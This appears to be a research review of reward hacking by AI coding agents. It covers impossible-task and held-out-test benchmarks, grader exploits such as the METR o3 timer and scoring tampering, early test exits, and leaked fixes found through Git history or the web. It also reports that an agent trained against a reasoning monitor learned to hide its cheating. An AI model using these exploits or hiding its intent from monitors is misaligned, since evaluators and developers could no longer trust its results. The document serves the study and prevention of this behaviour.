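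The near-zero rate with hidden tests partly follows from the design. An agent that has not seen the false value can hardly write code to match it, and most of the few remaining passes came from programs that accepted a wide range of possible expectations. The fall in honest performance is more informative, because it shows that the agents had also been using the tests for ordinary work. (How much performance a developer should give up in order to hide tests is a separate design question.)

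Read-only access keeps the tests useful, and it worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. But an agent that can read the tests can still write code that special-cases them. Allowing repeated submissions produced about five more cheats per hundred altered tasks and three more honest passes per hundred original ones. Each failed submission gives the agent information about what the tests expect and another chance to cheat.

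### Does an impossible task measure ordinary cheating?

The instruction to follow the description over the tests makes cheating easy to identify, but it also makes the situation unusual, because programmers rarely receive a deliberately false test along with an order to disregard it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) argues that *ImpossibleBench* shows whether a model can fabricate a pass when no honest solution exists, and that a separate measurement is needed of the model's tendency to take shortcuts when an honest solution does exist.

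Some of the counted cheats are arguably good work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of them correct a wrong test. In the scikit-learn case, the altered test asserted that a class and its copy were different objects, and Sonnet 3.7 changed the assertion back and explained why. This disobeyed an instruction but made the test correct again. Since the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests, their cheating rates may overstate how often they did something harmful. GPT-5's error code is harder to defend, because it leaves a fault in the program for later users.

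The set-up also gave the agents no proper way to stop. The instructions told them to stop, but the software kept them working for a fixed number of turns and reported each failure. When Zhong and colleagues added a phrase that ended the run, most of GPT-5's cheating disappeared. The 54% is therefore a poor guide to what GPT-5 would do with a colleague who accepts "this test is wrong" as an answer. It may be a better guide to what happens in training, where honestly reporting a faulty test usually gets the same zero as any other failure.

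Faulty tests do occur without anyone planting them. Gabor and colleagues examined 154 LiveCodeBench problems and found nine whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers what it calls weak evidence that contrived tasks measure a broader tendency. It reports that models that cheat more on agentic tasks are also more likely to invent answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a command-line tool that does not exist.

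The 76% is best read as how often GPT-5 followed a visible test instead of an explicit instruction that conflicted with it, not as an estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats on tasks it could solve.

### Cheating when an honest solution exists

*EvilGenie* comes closer to that estimate. Gabor and colleagues used hard LiveCodeBench problems and left the tests unaltered. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a directory containing the problem, a solution file, a file of test cases and a script that ran the tests. When a test failed, the script printed the input, the agent's output and the expected output. The agents could read and edit all of these files, but they did not know that the researchers had held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, for later use.

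The researchers looked for cheating by running the held-out tests, checking whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and asking a language model to judge the final code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases. The researchers separated hard-coded answers from what they called heuristic solutions, which have some general structure but do not solve the problem. An example is a program that computes small cases by brute force and returns 0 for every large one.

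The nine problems with faulty tests are listed separately here as "ambiguous". Codex ran GPT-5, Claude Code ran Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Behaviour | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified test file, unambiguous | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, unambiguous | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
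| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Clear cheating was rare on problems with an honest solution. GPT-5 clearly cheated on only one problem, or 0.7%. That is far below 76%, but much of the difference probably comes from the kind of task, because GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on altered problems from the same contest collection.

In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems and Sonnet 4 on three. But with a similar set of tools in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on almost none of the altered contest problems and Sonnet 4 on about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code one of several valid answers than a wrong one. The stricter instructions in *ImpossibleBench* may also have contributed, and nine problems are too few to separate the two explanations.

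The held-out tests were less useful for detecting reward hacks than one might expect, because some honest attempts failed them too. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The pattern also missed some cheating. The paper counts 14 reward hacks, including those on ambiguous problems, and the held-out tests identified only the seven just mentioned. Of the other seven, three failed visible tests, usually because the agent had hard-coded only a few of the answers, and four passed every visible and held-out test. One of those four was a Gemini run that edited the test script but submitted a correct solution. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions also passed all the tests.

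The model judge did better on the unambiguous problems. GPT-5, which read only the problem and the final code, wrongly flagged one submission by Codex or Claude Code and missed no known case of cheating. On the ambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged two submissions and missed two cases of cheating, but most of these errors were in debatable cases. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to such a judge, though they might serve as a cheap first filter.

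That conclusion comes from a comparison with only 12 genuine positives. Reviewers also could not read every submission that no method had flagged, so they and the judge may both have missed some cheating. Contest solutions are also short. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to identify the cheats in *ImpossibleBench*, the models caught 86–89% on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One of the judges accepted the backward-compatibility excuse in the Django task.

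### Long tasks and tests that combine features

Held-out tests look much more valuable in the work of Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 large programs that agents build from a written specification. The tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features, and according to Zhao and colleagues they add no requirement that the specification lacks. For a program $c$, the measure is the difference between its two pass rates:

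$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{held-out}}(c)$$

In one database task, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test combines all three in a single query. One agent wrote a separate handler for each operation, and the handlers did not share information about the tables. Its program passed all of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones.

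Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished the models. Held-out scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two. The gap also grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

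In the most blatant exploit, Codex wrote a C compiler that only looked up stored answers. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software around the agent kept several versions and chose the one with the best visible score, which was the table. No weights changed during this run, but if a policy in training had produced both versions, reinforcement learning would have favoured the table for the same reason.

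Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most gaps came from programs like the database, whose features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which fits the definition used here because the program gets a high score without doing the intended job. But the gap does not show that the agent aimed at the visible tests. A programmer of modest skill who had never seen those tests might also build features that fail in combination, and the benchmark has no run without visible tests for comparison.

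When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, however, and barely changed on several others. In those cases the agents may have found the combinations too difficult.

More work on the same tests did not reliably close the gap either. In an earlier study by the same team, agents spent up to 100 steps making routines for graphics chips run faster. After ten steps, 26.4% of the routines ran faster in the visible test but brought no improvement when the researchers trained a full model with them. After 100 steps, that share had risen to 57.8%.

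### What held-out tests catch

In *SpecBench*, the table of stored outputs failed every held-out test, and in *EvilGenie*, no program with hard-coded answers passed the held-out tests on an unambiguous problem. Both papers also found that legitimate programs can fail held-out tests, so a failure alone doesn't prove that an agent cheated.

The two studies differ on programs that are partly general, mainly because they chose their held-out tests differently. Gabor and colleagues held out a random sample of the existing test cases, so a shortcut that passed the visible cases often passed the hidden ones too. Zhao and colleagues wrote held-out tests that used the program in ways the visible tests did not. In the library task, ten more random dates might all be ordinary weekdays. A tester following Zhao and colleagues' approach would choose a public holiday that falls on a late-opening day, because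 two rules interact there.

Even carefully designed tests can all miss the same kind of error. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed the whole suite and more than 97% of their own tests that combined features in valid programs. But its overall score on the held-out tests was 83.3%, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The original suite contained only valid programs, so it had not tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

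Program size probably also affects how held-out tests compare with a model judge. A judge can read a short contest solution in full and recognise a list of copied answers. In a 50,000-line program, the fault may be that two distant parts do not share information, which is easier to find by running the program. *SpecBench* did not test a judge on its programs, so nobody has yet compared the two methods directly on long tasks.

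### Newer models

The best available rates for newer models suggest improvement, at least at some companies. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. These problems are not the ones in *ImpossibleBench*, so the rates are not directly comparable with its results.

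In May 2026, Gabor and colleagues extended *EvilGenie* to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro. They found no significant trend in cheating over time across all the models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved. A model that can solve a problem has less reason to cheat on it, so the cheating may have moved to harder tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks and found that every frontier model it tested exploited faulty specifications to some extent. It also found the lowest rates in Claude models and the highest in xAI's Grok 4.

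The closest figures for the models of autumn 2026 measure related behaviour. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes giving models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and recording whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published the same month, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Both results concern limits that someone has stated or clearly implied. An agent that fits its code to a test it can read may not be crossing any such limit, as with the database whose features worked only one at a time.

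## What does grader code give away when the agent can read it?

A test file lists inputs and the results they should produce. The scoring script, which turns test results into a reward, shows details that a test file may not: where the grader keeps its reference answers, what it accepts as a sign of success, what it times and what it never checks. An agent that reads the script can plan its work to maximize the reward. If the agent's code also runs on the same machine as the grader, the agent may be able to change the grading result.

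### What a scoring script contains

Suppose the library's developers also want the function to be fast. Their grader might look like this:

```python
key = read_json("/grader/key.json")     # 20 dates and their correct answers
from submission import is_open          # loads the agent's code

start = clock()
answers = {date: is_open(date) for date in key}
seconds = clock() - start

print("PASS" if answers == key and seconds < 2 else "FAIL")
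```

A second program reads the output and gives a reward of 1 if it contains the word PASS.

The script shows where the answer key is stored, so an agent with permission to open that file can copy it. It signals success only by printing a word. The timer starts after the submission has loaded, so slow calculations that run during loading aren't counted. The script tests only 20 dates and never checks whether the function applies the opening rules.

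An agent could use some of this without tampering with anything. For example, it might work out the opening hours for the whole year while the submission loads, then answer each question instantly. That could be a sensible optimisation or a way round the time limit, depending on what the developers wanted.

### Sharing a machine with the grader

Graders usually have to run an agent's code to test it, so an agent that has read the grading script may be able to alter the result. In the script above, the second line loads the agent's function into the same process as the answer key, the clock and the comparison. Python code can inspect and replace most of what is in its own process, so the function could look up the answers when the grader calls it, substitute a clock that barely moves, or print PASS and end the program before the comparison runs. The agent has finished working by then, but,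 as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), it keeps acting through the code it left behind.

Running the grader in a separate process would protect its memory, but the two processes may still share files and installed programs. Houlamy and colleagues found an example in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one task, the agent must write a program that works in both Python and C. The grader ran the program as Python before running the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python code could overwrite the compiled program with one that printed the expected answer.

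Grading on a fresh machine doesn't solve the problem if the grader relies on output that the agent's code can alter. The standard SWE-bench software applies the agent's change in a new container (a lightweight isolated environment), but it takes the result from the test log, which the change can influence. Other frameworks separate the agent from the grader even less. METR's Task Standard ran the scoring code in the agent's own container under a different user account, and OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark reused the agent's machine.

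In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such weaknesses could do. They built BenchJack, an auditing agent told to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. The flaws that most often made this possible were environments shared by the agent and the grader, and graders that trusted output the agent could influence. Shared environments accounted for relatively few of the 219 flaws, but one such flaw could expose every task in a benchmark. Because BenchJack was told to look for exploits, its scores show what an agent could do, not how often an ordinary agent would try to exploit a benchmark.

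Reading the grader's code can help an agent even when it cannot reach the answers or fake the result. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 existing tasks so that a trusted program outside the test environment held the answers and made the final comparison. They told agents to attack the converted tasks and let them read all the grading code. The agents failed in 75% of their completed attempts. None of the successes came from a flaw in the separation, and most exploited weak tests in the original tasks. Agents without the code might have found some of those weak tests too, but an agent that can read the code can see directly which cases the grader doesn't check.

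### What METR saw in o3

The cases from METR's 2025 report described earlier cover most of what a scoring script can give away. o3 took the answer from the grader's memory, interfered with its timing, and redefined the comparison that decided success. Houlamy and colleagues cite another case from METR's tests, in which a model replaced the whole evaluator with a placeholder that accepted any submission.

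Published rates for this behaviour differ widely. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, summarising METR's evaluation of early versions of both models, gives a rate of roughly 1% of all task attempts for o3. Wang, Li and colleagues write that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked in more than 30% of METR's runs. The figures are compatible if they describe different sets of tasks. METR found a rate of 0.7% on HCAST and more than 43 times that on RE-Bench, or about 30%, so the figure from Wang, Li and colleagues appears to describe RE-Bench alone.

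Rates also varied within RE-Bench. OpenAI reports that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs on a task that involved speeding up an operation on a graphics chip. In some of these runs, it altered the calls to the timing functions so that they recorded a minimal runtime. In another task, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a model while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same. The evaluation times the new script and compares its weights with those from the original. An agent can pass both checks by skipping the training and copying the weights that the original script produced. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a post by an independent researcher, notes that METR found hacking in almost 100% of runs on this task.

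The scoring function was visible in both tasks, so visibility cannot explain why one rate was so much higher. The shortcut in the fine-tuning task is easier to think of and does not involve tampering with the grader, which probably made it more attractive. The figure of 5 in 24 also counts only tampering with the scoring function, so the full rate on the graphics-chip task may have been higher. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation failures, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in frontier models.

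METR also considered whether the models had misunderstood what they were supposed to do. Its 2025 report describes models that disavowed such strategies when asked about them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the systems knew the cheating went against the user's intentions and cheated anyway, which METR calls misalignment. A model's answer afterwards shows that it can recognise a cheat, but not that it was considering the user's wishes while it worked. Its reasoning during the run is better evidence of whether it was.

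### Exploits that spread through a training run

METR tested models whose training was already well advanced. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, saw exploits appear while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model. In its coding tasks, the agent had to add features until the code passed all the unit tests, which are small checks on individual parts of a program.

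Two exploits spread to nearly every environment. In one, the agent used a bug that let it exit before all the tests had run. In the other, its code raised an exception (a signal that normally reports an unusual condition) that made the test software skip the evaluation. Both worked because the environment treated the absence of failed tests as success, even when tests had not run.

Such tricks can spread to more tasks than a copied answer key, which helps only on its own task. An early exit, for instance, earns the full reward on any task with the same kind of grader. An agent could also stumble on either trick without reading the grader, and the reward would then reinforce it.

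Baker and colleagues also found exploits that depended on flaws in particular environments:

- Where tests covered little of the program, the agent wrote stubs instead of real implementations.
- It could not edit the tests or the testing framework, so it changed other code that they relied on until the tests passed trivially.
- It decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, recovering readable code from a compiled version that developers had failed to remove.
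- It created local copies of entire libraries, such as the data-analysis package pandas, to override their verification functions.
- It wrote code that read the test files and extracted the expected values.

In one transcript, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. In the same line of reasoning, it considered how to "fudge" the problem by making a verification function always return true.

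The researchers found many of these cases with a monitor, an ordinary GPT-4o model that read the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs and looked for signs of cheating. They noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them, but the monitor flagged the skipped tests first. Simple text searches could identify both exploits in hindsight, so the team could measure how many cases the monitor had caught. It caught 95%, compared with 60% for a version that could not see the agent's reasoning. These rates apply to two exploits that are easy to recognise once known, and nobody can calculate a rate for exploits that both the monitor and the researchers missed.

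In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in similar environments and let it edit the tests and testing framework, though its instructions were not to. The agent cheated in a steadily rising share of its solutions during training, and usually stated its intention in its reasoning. The researchers then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering a monitor of its reasoning. The new agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of it because the agent had stopped mentioning its plans. The monitor had become part of the grader, so training also taught the agent to evade it.

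These exploits arose in training that was meant to produce a useful model, whereas earlier work had often created the conditions for tampering on purpose. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, starting with flattery of a user's political views. They then gave it a task in which it could read and edit the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials, the result that Turner cites. The agents in OpenAI's run did not need to edit their reward code, because interfering with the evidence that the grader received was enough.

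### Shortcuts next to the task

For the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models realistic tasks that they could complete honestly. The tasks were of four kinds: processing data and training a model on it, finding the cause of a fault in service logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each model had a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task, and its general instructions did not mention evaluation or cheating. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct results, and a separate set of rules checked the run logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

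One task asked for the identifiers of certain requests in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight commands. In one run, o3 listed the task directory, found a metadata file that belonged to the grader, and got the correct answer in two commands by copying the precomputed identifiers from it.

In another task, the agent had to prepare data, train a model and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and worked out that it looked for three performance figures and a model file but never loaded the model. The agent invented plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed every check in the script, but the separate grader detected the false figures by recomputing the results on hidden data.

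The grader code revealed an answer in the log task and a gap in the checks in the training task. Leaked answers made up 24% of all the exploits, while 31% involved skipping required steps or faking their results, as R1-Zero did.

The benchmark is often cited for comparing two DeepSeek models. The paper reports an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Both models have the same architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The gap was similar in all four task families. The confidence intervals imply roughly 275 observations per model, or about two exploits by V3 and nearly 40 by R1-Zero. Those counts are small, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

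The cause of the difference is less certain. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. Thaman also did not examine whether R1-Zero's training environments contained leaks. The result is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging exploits, but it cannot show that exposure to grading information was responsible.

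Exploit rates also rose when the tasks became harder to solve honestly while the available shortcuts stayed the same. The harder versions had more data, more distracting files and tighter limits on time and memory.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
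| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman also tested the effect of access directly, by removing the grader's metadata and limiting the agent to the files it needed. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 4.1%, and in the log task o3 then did the work honestly. This is better evidence than METR's comparison of RE-Bench with HCAST, because the tasks and models stayed the same. Many exploits did not depend on those files, however, since the rate was still 4.1% without them. When Thaman added three other measures, including a better-protected grader and stricter checks of intermediate steps, the rate fell to 0.8%.

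Hiding the criteria did not by itself encourage honest work. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates jumped once the chains reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data or limits the agent couldn't test itself. Thaman attributes the jump to agents taking more shortcuts when they can't verify their own results. Longer chains also involve more work and more opportunities to cheat, so the hidden criteria may not be the only cause.

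### Faulty task or faulty model?

Some of these exploits may reflect a badly specified task rather than a disposition in the model. The RE-Bench fine-tuning task rewards a fast script that produces nearly the right weights, and copying the weights meets both criteria. The log task is even less clear. In a typical exploit of this kind, the model reasoned that a metadata folder beside the logs probably held an index, and that checking it first would be quicker than scanning hundreds of megabytes. A human engineer who found a ready-made index would probably use it. Under Thaman's rules, this is an exploit because the file belonged to the grader, but the agent may not have known that.

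This explanation is much less convincing for the empty model file. No ordinary reading of a request for a trained model and its performance figures allows invented figures. R1-Zero had also read the checker and relied on what the checker failed to check. In its reasoning, it described the choice as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. Models that reveal their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, in many cases as ordinary problem-solving.

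MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, reports in its September 2026 overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. This suggests that poor specification isn't the whole explanation, because clearer instructions should otherwise largely solve the problem.

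Comparing models on the same tasks is more informative because they all get the same specification. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios, including one adapted from a RE-Bench task. o3 hacked by far the most, often after explicit instructions not to, while Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Differences in ability could explain such results, since a weak model may fail to find the exploit, but they don't explain the results of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. There, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%) but had exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%.

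A flaw in the task and a tendency in the model can therefore both contribute to the same exploit. R1-Zero's empty file passed because the checker never loaded it, but most other models with the same checker exploited the benchmark far less often. The two causes are harder to separate during training, because a flawed environment can create the tendency. In OpenAI's run, the flawed environments rewarded exploits, which became widespread. Exploit rates dropped quickly after developers repaired the environments. That drop would look the same whether the model had become less inclined to exploit its grader or had only stopped using tricks that no longer earned reward.

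## How do finished solutions leak through repository history, files and the web?

An agent that finds the finished fix can copy it, whereas one that reads only the grading script still has to write a solution that passes. Environments built from old bugs are prone to this leak because the builder needs the developers' own fix to confirm that the tests fail without it and pass with it. The fix is usually also public in the project's later commits, pull requests and newer releases. The builder therefore has to recreate the project as it was before the fix, using materials that date from after it.

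### Why later commits survive a reset

Git, the version-control program behind most open-source projects, stores a project as a collection of objects and names each one with a hash, a fingerprint of its contents. Gui describes how these objects fit together. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree represents a directory and lists the blobs and other trees inside it. A commit points to one tree, so it records the whole project at one moment. It also records an author, a message and the hashes of its parents, the commits that came just before it. Git shows what a commit changed by comparing its tree with its parent's, since it doesn't store changes as such.

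A reference is a named pointer to a commit. Branches and tags are references, and so are remote-tracking branches, which record where the branches stood in the repository the builder copied. Git also keeps a reflog, a list of the commits each reference has pointed to.

Suppose the library project has four commits. Commit 2 contains a faulty holiday rule, commit 3 repairs it, and commit 4 changes something unrelated. The main branch points to commit 4. A builder copies the full repository and checks out commit 2, which returns the working files to their state before the repair. `git log` now lists only commits 2 and 1, because commits link only to their parents. But `git log --all` starts from every reference, including main, so it lists all four. The agent can then run `git show` on commit 3 and read the repair.

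Moving or deleting a reference doesn't delete any objects. It only changes which objects Git can reach by following links from the remaining references. Unreachable objects stay in storage until garbage collection removes them, and by default Git spares the recent ones for a grace period. The builder therefore has several steps to get through:

| What the builder does | What still leads to the repair | How an agent could find it |
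|---|---|---|
| Checks out commit 2 | The main branch, which still points to commit 4 | `git log --all` |
| Also moves main back to commit 2 | The remote-tracking branch, later tags and the reflog | `git log origin/main` |
| Also deletes all branches, tags and remote-tracking branches | The reflog | `git reflog` |
| Also clears the reflog | The unreachable objects | `git fsck --unreachable` |
| Also runs garbage collection with no grace period | Nothing in this repository | |

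In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small coding agents at the software company Snowflake. In their training images, the main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the old commit, and those commits included the repair. Their clean-up deletes every reference, removes the links to other repositories, clears the reflog and runs garbage collection. A failed clean-up step does not stop a run, so they also check afterwards that no references or links remain. They found through this check that an earlier run had gone 240 training steps without the clean-up.

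### Copies outside the repository

Removing the later commits closes only one route by which solutions leak. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post by Jain for the company Cursor, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing JSON data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on the machine, but that copy dated from after the repair and worked correctly. Although the copy contained no readable solution, the agent inferred from it that the bug had been repaired and began searching for the fix.

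Leftover files can also hold the answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an environment whose repair blocked the route through Git but left a readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere in the image. Replaying the old exploit would only have confirmed that it no longer worked, so finding the remaining route required a fresh attempt by an agent.

Agents can also get a solution through a package manager, since a newer release of a library contains the repaired code. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes runs in which o3 used pip, Python's package installer, to install the latest version of the library it had to repair, and then read the source. NIST had left the internet open so that agents could install the packages their tasks required. Cursor's set-up is stricter, allowing approved package registries but blocking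 the rest of the web. An agent could still get the fix from a newer release unless such a set-up also limits which versions it can download.

An agent with access to the open web can usually read the merged pull request and may also find copies of the benchmark. Jain reports that one agent found a mirror page showing the hidden tests and the reference solution, and that another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

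### When does reading history become looking up the answer?

Programmers routinely read a repository's history. An agent repairing the library function might search the log to find out why someone wrote the holiday rule, and an older commit could well explain it. Ludwig and colleagues allow their agents to inspect the old commit and everything before it, but count searching for later commits as a shortcut.

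Gui distinguishes honest use from cheating mainly by purpose. Running a routine `git log --all` is honest even if it happens to show later commits, but deliberately looking for the fix is cheating. Gui ranks the methods of cheating by how far they depart from normal engineering. Reading a later branch is the least serious, recovering unreferenced Git objects is worse, and searching the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests is the worst.

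It is often hard to tell from a command why an agent ran it. *The Verification Horizon* reproduces a run on WinForms, a library for building Windows programs, in which the agent searched the log for the number of a pull request related to the fix. The agent may have wanted background or the answer. The paper classes the search as mining the history, and notes that it can expose the solution if the checkout contains later commits. Gui had a similar difficulty with a task about a failing build, where agents searched the installed packages. In most tasks that would look like a search for leftovers, but anyone repairing a build would need to do it.

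Some later history is also useful in real maintenance. ETH SRI, a research group in Zurich, points out that agents will receive reports of bugs that a parallel change has already fixed. A good agent should notice this and not write another patch. Jain accepts that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses everything around a codebase, and that broad access may be part of the task. NIST's criterion is what the evaluator meant to measure, so a solution can spoil the measurement even if the agent broke no stated rule and had no reason to think it was cheating.

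The rates below depend on the definition used. The definition matters less for the effect of training, because a reward based on the tests is the same whether the agent came across the finished solution by accident or searched for it deliberately.

### The SWE-bench leak of 2025

In 2025, Jacob Kahn of Meta opened issue 465 in the SWE-bench repository, titled "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation". Agents working on SWE-bench Verified had run Git commands that showed them later commits, tags and reflog entries, some of which contained the reference solution. Members of the SWE-bench team described the cause as an ordinary bug. They had already written code to remove later history and thought it was enough. They also said the problem seemed to affect only more recent models.

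The team then removed later history from its environment images, and did further clean-up in early 2026. Images people had already downloaded did not change, and Cursor was still using old images for its 2026 study, as Jain acknowledges. The repair did not extend to SWE-bench Pro, a separate and harder benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that the Pro images still contained the reference solution, while the Verified images were clean.

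NIST's logs partly show how much the leak had affected results by then. Its evaluators searched old transcripts for cheating with a language model, and people checked every successful case. The Verified logs covered 498 tasks with one run per model. In some runs, Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits, including one that changed tests related to the bug, but it never saw the repair. Only o3 succeeded, twice, by reading newer code from outside the repository. Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 0.1% of the logs contain a success of this kind, since the search could have missed cases.

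NIST found the same kind of lookup on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The agent has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called a flag. GPT-5 found flags or walkthroughs on the web in three successful runs, and o3 did so in one. No other model succeeded this way. Such runs made up at least 0.3% of the logs. Agents also found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Across models and benchmarks, attempts at unintended solutions failed much more often than they succeeded.

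The web can matter much more when it hosts the benchmark itself. NIST cites tests by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, in which models with search tools looked up answers to the questions they were solving. Many of the benchmarks used were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. When Scale AI blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and memorised solutions, not to the Git leak. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks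 or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because models had memorised less of it. However, agents can still find solutions in a benchmark's Git history even when models have memorised little of it. Pro also had faulty tests. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after its reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken.

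### How much retrieval inflates scores

Cursor's study of SWE-bench Pro found retrieval on a much larger scale than NIST had. A language model audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without seeing which runs had passed. It found that in 57% of all runs, Opus had located the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the repair almost word for word. In 9%, Opus had extracted the repair from the repository's history. Opus had retrieved the solution in 63% of the successful runs.

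Cursor then replaced each repository's history with a single commit, blocked web access except to package registries, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. The size of the drops depends partly on the prompt, since telling the model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to find finished solutions.

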